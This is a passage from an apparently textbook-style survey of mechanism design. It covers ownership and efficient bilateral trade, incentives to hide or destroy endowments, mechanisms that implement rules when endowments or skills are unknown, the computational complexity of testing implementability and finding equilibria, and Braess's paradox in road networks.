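However, spreading ownership does not always make efficient trade possible. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) considers two people and two different assets. The assets are complements if the pair is worth more than the sum of their separate values, and substitutes if it is worth less.

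| | One person owns both | Each person owns one |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | Efficient trade impossible | Efficient trade possible |
| Substitutes | Efficient trade possible | Efficient trade impossible |

If Ann and Ben each own one of two adjoining plots that are worth more together, each would pay more to complete the pair than the other needs for giving up a single plot. That extra value can cover the payments needed to get both to report their values honestly. If one person owns both plots, the only efficient trade is to sell the pair, and the single-seller problem returns. The possibility result for a sole owner of substitutes is more fragile because it relies on cases where someone is better off with one asset than with two, such as patents with maintenance fees that the owner can't avoid.

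Initial ownership also matters when the designer cares about revenue as well as efficiency, a case Loertscher and Wasser study. Equal shares are still optimal if everyone's values come from the same distribution. If the distributions differ enough and revenue matters enough, it can be best to give the whole asset to the person likely to value it least. They compare this to startups whose founders plan from the beginning to sell to a large company that owns no share at the outset.

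Karsten Fieseler and colleagues showed in 2003 that if Ann's value also depends on what Ben knows, there may be no division of ownership that allows efficient trade. Even then, equal shares do as well as any other division when the players are alike.

### A right to take at a price

When an asset can't be divided, a designer can still modify simple ownership by giving someone else an option to buy the asset. Suppose Ann owns the workshop, but Ben may take it if he pays her a fixed price p. Lawyers call this a liability rule. A factory that may pollute if it pays damages is in Ben's position.

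Segal and Whinston show that efficient bargaining is still impossible, because Ann loses nothing by staying out of the bargaining if her value is exactly p, and neither does Ben if his value is 0 or 1. But the option reduces the subsidy needed for efficiency, and reduces it most when p equals Ann's expected value, here 1/2. Without bargaining, Ben would then take the workshop when his value was above 1/2, and its expected value to whoever had it would be 5/8. Efficient trade would raise this to 2/3. The difference, 1/24, is also the subsidy needed for efficient bargaining, compared with 1/6 under sole ownership.

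Without a subsidy, 1/2 is still the best price when values are uniform. With other distributions, the best price can differ from the owner's expected value, but it was close in every case Segal and Whinston computed.

A badly chosen option price can be worse than no option. If Ben may buy the workshop for 0.95, he rarely will, so the starting position hardly improves. But if Ann refuses to bargain, she now has a chance of selling at an excellent price, unless her value is above 0.95, and Ben is no worse off for having the option. Both therefore become slightly harder to satisfy. Segal and Whinston prove that for any distributions, prices close enough to either extreme do worse than simple ownership. Giving Ben a small share of the workshop, by contrast, would help.

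With several victims, the rule that minimizes the subsidy requires the polluter to pay damages equal to the total expected harm, but gives all of the money to a single resident. Segal and Whinston explain that this is meant to limit how much any individual can gain by holding out. A legislature that also cared about fairness would be unlikely to adopt the rule.

### Investment before trade

Equal shares help the workshop go to the partner who values it more, but they can discourage the partners from improving it. Suppose Ann can repair the roof at a cost of 0.15 before the partners learn their values. The repair adds 0.2 to the workshop's value for whoever ends up with it, and the other partner can see that she has done it. If they own half each and then play the bidding game, they share the benefit equally. Ann gets only 0.1, so she doesn't repair the roof, although the repair is worth more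 than it costs.

If she were the sole owner, she would recover the full 0.2, either by using the workshop or through a higher price. In general, her return is 0.2 times her share, provided the side payment takes the repair into account. She will therefore repair the roof if she owns at least 75%. Trade can be efficient if she owns up to 79%, so a share between 75% and 79% allows both the repair and efficient trade. But if the repair cost 0.18, she would need to own 90%, and the designer would have to choose between them.

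The conflict arises because Ben benefits from Ann's work. If an investment raises only the investor's own value, Groves payments already give the right incentive, as William Rogerson showed in 1992, provided the designer sticks to the announced mechanism. *A mechanism-design approach to property rights* (Dworczak and Muir, 2023) studies what happens when nobody can make that commitment. A person decides whether to invest in a resource, and whoever controls trade later, such as a regulator, then chooses the rules that suit them. The regulator may take most of the gain, and an investor who expects this may not invest. The designer can protect the investor by granting rights in advance that the later rules must respect, but strong rights make it harder to move the resource to a better user.

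The best set of rights in their model needs at most two items. One is an option to own, which lets the investor keep the resource by paying a price fixed in advance. This is full ownership if the price is zero and no right if the price is high enough. The designer needs a second right only if the investment is expensive. If the designer can observe the investment, this right is a cash reward for making it. Otherwise, under some further conditions, it is a free right to part of the resource. For radio spectrum or mining, the result typically resembles a renewable lease with a known renewal price. The model has only one possible investor, so it shows how strong the investor's rights should be but not whom the designer should choose as the investor.

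## Endowments the designer cannot see

A designer who redistributes goods has to know who owns what. Often only the owners know, and they may gain by hiding some of their goods. A mechanism that relies on wrong information may require people to hand over goods they don't have.

### Hiding goods and destroying them

Suppose Ann owns 10 units of good X, Ben owns 10 units of good Y, and each values a bundle at the quantity of X times the quantity of Y. At competitive prices the goods trade one for one, and each person ends up with 5 units of both goods, a bundle each values at 25.

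Now Ann hides 4 units of X and brings 6 to market. People with these preferences spend half their wealth on each good, so Ann sells 3 units of X and Ben sells 5 units of Y. Ann leaves the market with 3 units of X and 5 of Y, adds the 4 units she hid, and consumes 7 of X and 5 of Y. If she had destroyed the 4 units, trade would have been the same, but she would have consumed only 3 of X and 5 of Y.

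| What Ann does with 4 units of X | Ann consumes (X, Y) | Her utility | Ben consumes (X, Y) | His utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brings them to market | 5, 5 | 25 | 5, 5 | 25 |
| Hides them | 7, 5 | 35 | 3, 5 | 15 |
| Destroys them | 3, 5 | 15 | 3, 5 | 15 |

Ann gets 5 units of Y however much X she brings, so she gains by hiding more X and loses by destroying more. Ben has the same reason to hide his goods. If both hide 4 units, each consumes 7 units of their own good and 3 of the other's, for a utility of only 21.

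With other preferences, destroying goods can benefit their owner. *A note on Gale's example* (Aumann and Peleg, 1974) gives an example in which one trader owns 20 units of X, the other owns 10 of Y, and the first ends up with 4 units of X and 2 of Y. If she throws away half of her X before trading, she gets 5 of each. One utility function that produces these numbers is 1/(1/x² + 1/y²), which makes the goods poor substitutes. Halving the supply of X then multiplies its price relative to Y by eight, so her remaining 10 units are worth four times as much as the original 20. With the product utility, the price only doubles, which leaves the value of her goods unchanged.

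Lahiri (2008), in *Manipulation of market equilibrium via endowments*, shows that the same thing can happen when people trade a single good for money. Suppose Ann and Ben each value their first two units at 10 apiece and any further unit at 1, and Ann owns all six units. The price is 1, and after trading, Ann's goods and money are worth 24 to her. If she destroys three units before trading, the price rises to 10 and her total to 30. Hiding them would leave her even better off. A monopolist who cuts output to raise the price does much the same. The effect shrinks when there are many traders.

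### Why efficient rules invite hiding

Competitive markets can reward people for hiding goods. Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1979 that the same is true of any rule that always selects Pareto-optimal allocations and leaves nobody worse off than if they had kept their endowment. If the designer applies such a rule to the endowments people claim, in some situations somebody gains by withholding goods.

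William Thomson extended the result in 1987 to people who recover only part of what they hide. In the first example, Ann gains as long as she recovers more than half. *Manipulation via Withholding* (Yi, 1991) showed that both results hold without the participation constraint, so every Pareto-optimal rule is vulnerable to hiding. A rule that gave everything to Ann, for instance, would lead Ben to hide his goods.

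Destruction is easier to prevent. Lahiri considers people for whom a unit of money is always worth the same, and a rule that gives Ann the whole gain from trade and Ben what his own goods are worth to him. Neither gains by destroying goods, because Ann would reduce the total value and Ben would reduce what he receives.

Ben can still gain by hiding goods. Suppose he owns two units, the first worth 1 to him and the second worth 0.5, and Ann values each at 2. Under the rule he sells her both for 1.5. If he hides one, he sells the other for 1 and keeps a unit worth 1 to him, for a total of 2.

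Postlewaite's theorem applies when the designer relies on what people say about their own goods. If people also know what the others own, the designer can cross-check their claims, as Maskin's mechanism does with preferences.

### Goods on the table

In *Feasible Nash Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (1995), Hurwicz, Maskin and Postlewaite worked out when a designer can implement a social choice rule without seeing players' endowments. They require a mechanism to be feasible after every combination of messages, including those that are not equilibria. The goods that some players receive must equal the goods that others give up, and nobody may have to give up more than they own. Earlier mechanisms usually met the first requirement but not the second.

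The designer can't see endowments, so the outcome can depend only on the players' messages. The messages available to a player can depend on that player's own endowment but not on anyone else's. Players can't claim more than they own, because the designer makes them put the goods they claim on the table. They can claim less, but they must put down something.

Some limit of this kind on messages is unavoidable. Suppose the rule takes 5 units of X from Ann in one state, and consider the messages that lead to this outcome. Now suppose she owns only 3 units and nobody else's endowment has changed. The others can still send the same messages. If Ann could still send hers, the designer would have to give the others 5 units but could collect at most 3 from her. So she must be unable to send that message when she owns only 3 units. This argument doesn't depend on how the players choose their messages,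 so it holds for every equilibrium concept.

Hurwicz and colleagues first assume that the designer knows the players' preferences. In their mechanism, three or more players each announce what everybody owns, and the outcome depends on how much the announcements agree.

1. If all the announcements are the same, the designer carries out the rule for those endowments.
2. If some players put more on the table than anybody else said they owned, those players divide everything on the table equally. The rest lose what they put down.
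3. In any other disagreement, the designer divides the goods on the table according to how much the other players contradict each other. Ann's share, for example, is proportional to the gap between what Ben and Cara each claim to own and what the other says about it. If Ben and Cara agree about each other, Ann gets nothing.

Suppose Cara joins Ann and Ben and owns 5 units of each good. The goods still trade one for one, and everybody ends up with 5 of each. The next table shows what happens to Ann if everyone is honest about Ben and Cara.

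| Ann puts down | Ben and Cara say she owns | What decides | Ann consumes (X, Y) | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Agreement | 5, 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 10 | Disagreement | 4, 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | Agreement | 7, 4.1 | 28.6 |
| 10 | 6 | Ann exceeds the others' estimates | 15, 15 | 225 |

Hiding goods no longer helps Ann if the others tell the truth, because she loses the 6 units on the table and keeps only the 4 she hid. The shared lie in the third row would be better for her than the truth, but it is not an equilibrium because she can put all her goods on the table and take everything. No unanimous lie is an equilibrium. Since nobody can exaggerate their own goods, such a lie must understate what somebody owns, and that person can expose it.

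Disagreements are never equilibria either. Players who would get nothing can do better by putting less on the table. Players who get a share can increase it by accepting the others' claims about themselves, because this removes contradictions that were raising the others' shares. As with Maskin's contest of numbers, it is hard to predict how people would play this part of the game. The proof also assumes that everyone always wants more of every good. The product utility doesn't quite satisfy this, because extra X is worth nothing to someone who has no Y.

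### Why hiding creates a participation constraint

Hurwicz and colleagues prove that when players can hide goods, the designer can implement a choice function if and only if it leaves nobody worse off than their endowment. This assumes three or more players with continuous preferences who always want more. If the designer doesn't know preferences either, the function must also be monotonic. In that case players also send a message about preferences, and once they agree on endowments, the designer runs a mechanism like Maskin's for the announced goods.

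The participation constraint applies here even if the designer can force everyone to take part, whereas in the workshop example it came from an owner's right to refuse to trade. Suppose a rule would make Ann worse off than keeping her goods. She can put a tiny amount on the table and hide the rest. The designer can't take more than she puts on the table, so she ends up with almost her whole endowment, or something better.

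The participation constraint limits redistribution. In the example of choosing a division by moving goods, the second consumer started with 9 and 3 units, worth 27, and the designer wanted to leave them with 4 of each, worth 16. No mechanism can achieve this if consumers can hide goods and the designer cannot see endowments. The competitive rule satisfies the constraint, and it is monotonic if every competitive allocation lies in the interior of the feasible set. In that case, the designer can implement it if the players know what the others own, even though Ann could profit by hiding goods from an ordinary market.

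If players can destroy goods but not hide them, the condition is weaker. It is enough for the choice function to leave everybody with something and, if the designer doesn't know preferences, to be monotonic. Players can't consume goods they have destroyed, so the designer can take much more from them without giving them a reason to lie.

The mechanism needs an extra rule when people can destroy their goods but not hide them. Hurwicz and colleagues give an example with one good, of which Ann owns 1 unit, Ben 3 and Cara 4. Each puts everything they own on the table. Ann wrongly says that Ben owns 5, Ben wrongly says that Ann owns 2, and all other statements are true. Only Ann and Ben contradict each other, so Cara gets all 8 units. If Ben could hide goods, he would keep some of his 3 units off the table. If he can only destroy them, neither he nor Ann can do better by changing their message,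 so the wrong outcome is an equilibrium.

The extra rule gives everyone some share whenever there are three different estimates of what one player owns. If Ann says Ben owns 5 units and Cara says 3, Ben can destroy one of his 3 units. The 2 he has left make a third estimate, so he receives an eighth of the 7 units that remain.

Hurwicz and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanisms require far more information than necessary, and Lu Hong and Scott Page later reduced the size of the messages. *Implementation with unknown endowments in a two-trader pure exchange economy* (Hurwicz, 2006) covers the case with no third player to settle a disagreement.

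### Skills can be exaggerated too

A designer can't inspect people's skills directly. Yoshihara and Yamada (2018), in *Nash Implementation in Production Economies with Unequal Skills*, study people who produce something together, such as crews that share a fishing ground. Each person's contribution is their skill multiplied by their hours, and the total contribution determines output. The designer sees everyone's hours and the total output, but not who produced what. The designer can't set people's hours and can only divide the output afterwards.

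In their mechanism, people report their own skills and everybody's preferences. The designer calculates how much the group would have produced if the reported skills were true, and compares this with actual output. A mismatch shows that somebody who worked has lied, but lies can also cancel out and leave no mismatch.

| | Hours | True skill (fish per hour) | Fish caught | Claimed skill | Fish implied by the claim |
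|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Cara | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | | 18 | | 18 |

To break up such lies, the mechanism gives the whole catch to anyone who did no work and claimed the highest skill whenever the claims don't match the output. If there is no such person, nobody gets anything. Ann could stop working and claim a skill of 6. The claims would then imply a catch of 14 fish, but Ben and Cara would have caught only 10, and Ann would get all 10. Ben could get 12 in the same way. To keep both of them from doing this, the designer would have to give them at least 22 fish between them, but there are only 18.

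The check assumes that the designer knows exactly how much a given amount of skilled work produces. Yoshihara and Yamada give Norway's fisheries as an example, but a real catch also depends on the weather and the fish stock, so a mismatch would not prove that anyone had lied.

The check also provides no information about the skill of someone who does no work. Yoshihara and Yamada therefore need a condition besides monotonicity, which they call non-manipulability of unused skills. Suppose a rule selects an allocation in which Cara is idle, but drops it when her skill changes, although it is still efficient. Under this condition, the rule may not replace it with an allocation that differs only in Cara's hours and share of output. With three or more people, a mechanism of this type can implement an efficient rule that always gives everyone some output and some free time if and only if the rule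 satisfies both conditions.

One rule that fails the new condition is the "maximal workfare solution", which gives the least skilled person the largest possible welfare payment on condition that they work as much as efficiency allows. Suppose Cara is the least skilled, and each of her first three hours of work is as bad for her as losing 2 fish. If she can catch only 1 fish an hour, efficiency requires her to be idle. If she can catch 2, working up to three hours and keeping the extra fish is as efficient as being idle, so the rule requires her to work three hours.

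Cara is indifferent between working and staying idle. The others send the same messages either way, because they report only their own skills, and their hours and shares don't change. If she stays idle and claims the lower skill, nobody has a reason to change their message, so the idle allocation remains an equilibrium. The rule is monotonic, so the designer could implement it if skills were known.

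The problem arises only when someone is exactly indifferent between working and not working. It also does not arise if each additional unit of skilled work adds less output than the one before. In that case every efficient rule satisfies the new condition, so monotonicity is enough.

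## Computing a mechanism and checking what it implements

The conditions for implementation are useful only if a designer can check whether a particular rule meets them. A few lines of reasoning were enough to check the council's rule, but checking one with thousands of states requires a computer.

### Testing a rule from a table

Suppose a table lists every player's ranking in every state, along with the outcomes the rule selects there. With n players, m outcomes and S states, it contains n × m × S ranks. A program can test monotonicity by searching the table:

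1. Take an ordered pair of states, θ and θ′, and an outcome a that the rule selects in θ but not in θ′.
2. Look for a player and an outcome b such that the player ranks b no higher than a in θ, but above a in θ′.
3. If there is no such player, stop, because the rule is not monotonic. Otherwise go on to the next case.
4. If no cases are left, the rule is monotonic.

*Correlated equilibrium implementation* states the condition as a search for a whistle-blower in each ordered pair of states. The search also finds the test outcomes that a mechanism can offer. For the council's rule, only four of the six ordered pairs need checking, because the rule selects the playground in both states 2 and 3. With three neighbours and two other options, the program checks at most 24 combinations. In general it checks at most n × m² × S², which is never more than the square of the number of ranks in the table,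 so the test takes polynomial time.

A rule that passes may still fail no veto power, which the program can check by counting how many players rank each outcome first. For rules that fail it, Sjöström's procedure removes awkward outcomes from the players' lower contour sets until nothing changes. There are at most n × m² × S entries to remove, so this also takes polynomial time.

### Why the table is the obstacle

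The table itself can be enormous. If n voters may hold any strict ranking of m options, there are (m!)ⁿ states.

| Options | Voters | States | Ordered pairs of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 216 | 46,440 |
| 4 | 4 | 331,776 | about 110 billion |
| 5 | 5 | about 25 billion | about 6 × 10²⁰ |

A computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need almost 20,000 years for the last row.

Sometimes a theorem replaces the search. If all strict rankings are possible and a social choice function can produce at least three outcomes, the designer only has to check whether it is a dictatorship. Restricting the possible preferences also helps. Suppose five voters choose among five bus stops on a street, and each has a favourite stop and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Only 16 of the 120 rankings are single-peaked in this way. That leaves about a million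 states, which still form about a trillion pairs.

Novikov cites a result by Partha Dasgupta, Peter Hammond and Maskin that, for single-peaked preferences and other "rich" sets of rankings, a social choice function that is fully Nash implementable must also make honesty a dominant strategy. The designer can therefore first test whether honesty is dominant, which takes about 79 million comparisons, and discard any function that fails. A function that passes may still need a more elaborate mechanism than asking people for their rankings. For example, if the council picks the median of the five voters' favourite stops, honesty is a dominant strategy, but all five naming the same wrong stop is also a Nash equilibrium, because no single voter can move the median.

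Most rules people use can be described much more briefly than by a table. The Borda count takes one sentence to describe, and a short program can find its winners for any number of voters. Two lists of rankings and one outcome are enough to prove that such a rule violates monotonicity, so testing monotonicity is in coNP for rules with short descriptions.

It is also as hard as any problem in that class. Any formula with true-or-false variables can be turned into a rule by assigning a voter to each variable and counting the variable as true when that voter prefers the garden to the playground. The rule selects the garden, the playground and the library in every state, except that it drops the library when all voters rank it first and the formula is true. If the formula can never be true, the rule always selects all three, so it is monotonic. If the formula can be true, the rule drops the library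 in a state where everybody ranks it first but selects it where everybody ranks it last, which violates monotonicity. Testing whether this rule is monotonic therefore determines whether the formula can ever be true.

### Private information

When players have private information, the answer depends on whether the designer wants partial or full implementation. In *Complexity of Strong Implementability* (2009), Thielen and Krumke study Bayesian equilibrium when the designer can use payments. The input is a table of each player's value for each outcome at every combination of types, along with the probability of each combination and the social choice function.

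Partial implementation is easy to check. Suppose a function gives Ann a garden if she values it at 10 but not if she values it at 40. For honesty to be an equilibrium, Ann must receive at least 40 more for reporting 40 than for reporting 10, or she would report 10 when her value is 40. She must also receive at most 10 more, or she would report 40 when her value is 10. No payments satisfy both conditions, so the function cannot be partially implemented.

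To find such conflicts, a program draws an arrow from each type to every other type and labels it with the most by which the payment for that lie may exceed the payment for the truth. Suitable payments exist exactly when no cycle of arrows has a negative total. Here the labels are −40 and 10, which add up to −30, so no suitable payments exist. Standard algorithms find negative cycles quickly.

For full implementation, the designer also has to eliminate every bad equilibrium. Dilip Mookherjee and Stefan Reichelstein showed in 1990 that it is enough to start from a mechanism that asks for types and add extra messages, which Thielen and Krumke call flags. As with Cara's request for a coin toss in the garden vote, somebody must gain by using the flag in the bad equilibrium, but nobody may gain by using it when the others are honest. Another player gets a "counterflag" to ensure that nobody uses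 the flag in equilibrium.

The problem is hard because there can be so many equilibria to eliminate. Three neighbours with ten types each have only 1,000 combinations of types, but each neighbour has 10¹⁰ ways to choose a report for every type, so there are 10³⁰ combinations of strategies. Thielen and Krumke prove that the numbers needed to describe the payments and flags stay reasonably short. A computer can then check the combinations one at a time, reusing the same memory, which puts the problem in PSPACE. They conjecture that it is PSPACE-complete. With a single player, linear programming solves it in polynomial time.

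The task is smaller with dominant strategies, because whether a message is dominant doesn't depend on what the other players do. The designer can therefore examine pairs of type combinations, of which there are at most a million in the example, instead of whole strategies. Krumke and Thielen, in *Strong Implementation of Social Choice Functions in Dominant Strategies*, use this to show that the problem is in NP, and suspect that it is NP-complete.

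*Full implementation of social choice functions in dominant strategies* gives a fast algorithm for mechanisms in which players report only their types. It finds payments for partial implementation, then lowers some of them slightly to break ties between telling the truth and lying. Its running time is proportional to the number of players times the number of type combinations times the cube of the number of outcomes.

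### Searching for the best mechanism

So far the designer has started with a rule. In automated mechanism design, the designer states a goal and a computer looks for the mechanism that comes closest to it. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, introduced this approach in 2002. The input consists of

- a finite list of outcomes,
- a finite list of types for each player and the probability of each type,
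- each type's utility from each outcome, and
- an objective, such as the sum of utilities, with a target for its expected value.

The designer cannot use payments and must determine whether some mechanism reaches the target when everyone is honest, with honesty either a dominant strategy or a Bayesian equilibrium. This is partial implementation, since the mechanism may also have equilibria that miss the target.

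The design problem is NP-complete if the mechanism has to be deterministic, even with two players and the sum of utilities as the objective. Conitzer and Sandholm prove this for dominant strategies by reduction from the independent set problem, which asks whether a network has K points with no two linked. In their reduction, each player's type is a point in the network.

- If both players report the same point, the mechanism can choose a generous outcome, worth 2 to each, or a modest one, worth 1 to each.
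- If they report two linked points, the mechanism can meet the target only by giving one player a huge payoff and the other a payoff of 1.

The player who gets 1 could copy the other's report instead, and would gain if this led to a point with the generous outcome. So two linked points can't both have the generous outcome. The target requires K points with that outcome, and those K points solve the puzzle.

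The problem becomes easy if the mechanism may use lotteries. The unknowns are the probability of each outcome for each combination of reports. The honesty constraints and the objective are weighted sums of these probabilities, so the problem is a linear programme, which computers can solve in polynomial time. With two players, ten types each and five outcomes, there are 500 unknowns. There are at most 2,000 honesty constraints for dominant strategies and 200 for Bayesian equilibrium. The method works for any fixed number of players, but the number of type combinations grows exponentially with the number of players.

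Lotteries can also improve the result. In an example from Conitzer and Sandholm, Ann has two equally likely types and Ben has one.

| | Ann, type 1 | Ann, type 2 | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Playground | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Library | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Ideally, the council would choose the library for type 1 and the garden for type 2. But type 1 prefers the garden to the library, so she would pretend to be type 2. The best deterministic mechanism gives type 1 the playground, for an average total of 5. If the council instead tosses a coin between the playground and the library for type 1, her expected utility is 1, the same as she would get by lying, and the average total rises to 5.5.

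This also shows why it is risky to consider only the honest equilibrium. Type 1 is indifferent between honesty and lying, so lying is an equilibrium too, with an average total of only 4.5. The council can fix this by making the playground slightly more likely than the library, but a program that only maximizes the honest result won't necessarily make that change.

Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, argues that many real applications can't use lotteries. He asks whether a computer can find the deterministic mechanism with the highest expected welfare in polynomial time when the number of players is fixed. Payments must sum to zero, honesty must be a dominant strategy, and no player may ever end up with a loss. If money may leave the group at no cost to welfare, Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments solve the problem. Without any payments, it is NP-hard, even if only one player reports a type. Conitzer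 wrote the question for a research programme in 2015 and posted it in October 2026, still as an open problem.

### Checking the equilibria of a given mechanism

A designer who wants to know whether all the equilibria of an existing mechanism are good has to examine the game in each state. Maskin's own mechanism is an exception, at least for equilibria without randomization, because the proof of Maskin's theorem covers them all.

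Finding the equilibria is simple if players don't randomize. A program goes through every cell of the payoff table and checks whether anybody gains by switching, as we did for the neighbours' 27 combinations of votes. Mixed strategies make it much harder. Gilboa and Zemel proved in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria* (1989) that several natural questions about Nash equilibria are NP-complete for two players, such as whether a game has an equilibrium that gives each player at least a given amount, or one that uses only certain strategies. Deciding whether a game has just one equilibrium is coNP-complete.

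*New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2008) derives these results and several more from a single game. The game is built from a formula with n variables and a list of clauses, each giving alternatives of which at least one must hold. Two players choose at the same time whether to state a value for one variable, challenge a variable, challenge a clause or play safe.

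| A player's action | Payoff if the other player states a value |
|---|---|
| States a value | n − 1, or n − 4 if the two contradict each other |
| Challenges a variable | 0 if the other's statement is about that variable, n otherwise |
| Challenges a clause | 0 if the other's statement makes the clause true, n otherwise |
| Plays safe | n − 1 |

If one player plays safe, the other gets 0 unless they also play safe, in which case each gets a tiny amount. Both playing safe is therefore always an equilibrium.

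If some setting of the variables makes the formula true, both players can choose at random among its n values, and each then earns n − 1. Challenging a variable pays 0 one time in n and n otherwise, which averages n − 1. Challenging a clause pays at most n − 1 on average, because at least one of the n values makes the clause true. So this is a second equilibrium. If the setting left some clause false, challenging that clause would always pay n, and the players would switch. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the game has no other equilibria.

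A designer who wants both players to play safe therefore can't confirm that this is the only equilibrium without finding out whether the formula can be true. A designer who wants high payoffs faces the same problem. Each player gets n − 1 in the good equilibria and almost nothing in the safe one, so even a rough estimate of the best equilibrium's total payoff would show whether the formula can be true. In an earlier version, *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (2002), Conitzer and Sandholm note that a designer needs to know how good or bad the other equilibria are before judging a game.

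These results describe the worst case. Programs that guess which actions the players use and then solve for the probabilities are often fast in practice.

Correlated equilibria, in which a mediator may privately recommend actions, are much easier to check. Gilboa and Zemel show that most of the same questions then take polynomial time, because linear inequalities define the set of correlated equilibria. For each state, the designer can use a linear programme to find the highest probability of a bad outcome in any correlated equilibrium. In the neighbours' vote, the programme has 27 unknown probabilities and 18 inequalities ensuring that no player gains by disobeying the mediator. If the highest probability is zero in every state, all the Nash equilibria are good too, because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. If it is above zero in some state, the mechanism may still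 have only good Nash equilibria.

Private information makes even equilibria without randomization hard to find. A player with ten types and five actions has almost ten million strategies, although the game's description is short. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that deciding whether a Bayesian game has any equilibrium without randomization is NP-complete, even for symmetric games with two players.

### Games too large to write down

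A game's table, like a rule's, can be too large to write out. In a Boolean game, each player sets some true-or-false variables and wants a formula to be true. If two players control 20 variables each, the formulas may fit on a few lines, but the table would have about a trillion cells.

Ianovski (2016), in *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games*, shows that in two-player Boolean games where the players may randomize, deciding whether some equilibrium meets given payoff guarantees is NEXP-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems whose "yes" answers have proofs a computer can check in exponential time. For games written as tables, the same question is only NP-complete. Unlike NP-hardness, NEXP-hardness proves that no polynomial-time method exists.

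Designers who can only adjust an existing game face computationally hard problems even when they have the full payoff table. Chen, Layegh Khavidaki and colleagues (2023) prove in *Game Implementation* that finding suitable payment promises is NP-hard even with two players and a budget of zero, and redistributing resources in Boolean games is also hard.

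## Adding and removing actions

Many designers start with an existing game and can change only which actions are available. For example, a city can close a road, and a council can remove an option from a ballot. The designer usually has to know the players' preferences.

### What each change does to an equilibrium

A combination of actions s is a Nash equilibrium if

u_i(a, s_−i) ≤ u_i(s) for every player i and every action a open to i,

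where s_−i stands for the other players' actions. Each available action adds one inequality to this list. Removing actions that are not part of s shortens the list, and adding actions lengthens it. Three facts follow.

- An equilibrium survives any removal that leaves its own actions in place.
- Removal can also create equilibria, by taking away the switches that used to upset a combination.
- Adding actions can destroy an old equilibrium, but it can't turn an old combination into a new one. A player who gained by switching before can still make the same switch.

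In *Electric Boolean games*, Harrenstein, Turrini and Wooldridge (2015) prove the first two facts for games in which players don't have enough resources to take some of their actions.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows all three. In the version Ianovski uses, two prisoners decide whether to talk to the police, and lower numbers mean longer sentences. Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Ben stays silent | Ben talks |
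|---|---|---|
| Ann stays silent | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| Ann talks | 0, −5 | −4, −4 |

In the only equilibrium, Ann and Ben both talk. If the designer stops both from talking, they are better off. If the designer stops only Ann, Ben still talks in the new equilibrium, and Ann gets −5, which is worse than before.

If the designer instead adds an action that lets Ann ask for a lawyer and get −3 when Ben talks, "both talk" is no longer an equilibrium. But no added action can make "both stay silent" an equilibrium, because either prisoner could still talk and go free.

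This limit applies to combinations of actions, so new actions may still lead to an old outcome. Suppose each prisoner may sign a form that commits the signer to silence if the other signs too, and to talking otherwise. If both sign, both stay silent and get −1. If one refused, the other would talk and the one who refused would get −4 or −5, so both signing is an equilibrium. Both talking is still an equilibrium, because a prisoner who signs alone still talks. However, talking is now weakly dominated, since signing is never worse and is better when the other signs.

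### An equilibrium or the only one

A designer can make a combination of actions an equilibrium by removing every action that a player would gain by switching to while the others keep their actions. This is the smallest set of removals that works, and a program can find it by checking each player's actions once.

Making the combination the only equilibrium can take more. In the next game, Ann chooses a row, Ben chooses a column, and the designer wants them to choose top and left.

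| | Ben: left | Ben: right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: top | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: middle | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Ann: bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The original equilibrium is middle and right. Ann's only profitable switch from top and left is to the middle row, so removing that row makes top and left an equilibrium. But it also makes bottom and right an equilibrium, because Ann's only profitable switch from there was to the middle row too. The players might now end up there with 1 each, which is worse for Ann than the original equilibrium and no better for Ben. To prevent this, the designer also has to remove the bottom row or the right column.

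A designer who may remove any action can make any outcome of the game an equilibrium by leaving each player only the action that leads to it. That amounts to giving orders, so the problem is interesting only when some actions can't be removed or the designer wants to leave the players some freedom.

### Braess's paradox

In road networks, the designer wants to leave drivers a choice. Dietrich Braess discovered in 1968 that adding a road can slow every driver down. *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, Roughgarden's 2007 survey, gives a version of his example.

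A very large number of drivers travel from S to T. The northern route is a narrow road followed by a wide one, and the southern route is a wide road followed by a narrow one. A wide road always takes 1 hour. A narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it. In equilibrium, half the drivers take each route, and each trip takes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 hours.

The city then builds a link that takes no time and lets drivers use both narrow roads.

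| Where the drivers are | Time on an old route | Time on the new route |
|---|---|---|
| Half on each old route | 1.5 | 1 |
| Everyone on the new route | 2 | 2 |

The first drivers to use the link save half an hour, so the old routes are no longer an equilibrium. Once everyone has switched, the trip takes 2 hours, and nobody can save time by going back. If the city closes the link, the trip takes 1.5 hours again.

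The hard part here is choosing which links to close, since a network with 50 links has about a quadrillion subsets of them. Unwanted equilibria are not a problem, because every equilibrium of such a network has the same travel times. Those times are also easy to compute.

How much a designer can gain depends on how delays grow with traffic. If the delay on every link is linear in its traffic, closing links never cuts the travel time by more than a factor of 4/3, the factor in Braess's example. With arbitrary increasing delays, the factor can reach half the number of junctions, rounded down. Roughgarden describes a network with eight junctions in which closing three links cuts the time from 4 to 1. Closing k links cuts the time by a factor of at most k + 1. These limits hold when all drivers share one origin and one destination. With two origin-destination pairs, the factor can grow exponentially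 with the size of the network.

Finding the best set of links may take too long, and Roughgarden proves that no fast method always finds a set that is nearly as good.

| Delays | Guarantee from closing nothing | Guarantee no fast method can beat, unless P = NP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Within 4/3 of the best time | 4/3 |
| Any increasing delays, n junctions | Within n/2 (rounded down) of the best time | n/2 (rounded down) |

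So no polynomial-time method has a better worst-case guarantee than leaving every road open. Even distinguishing networks without the paradox from those where it is most severe is NP-hard.

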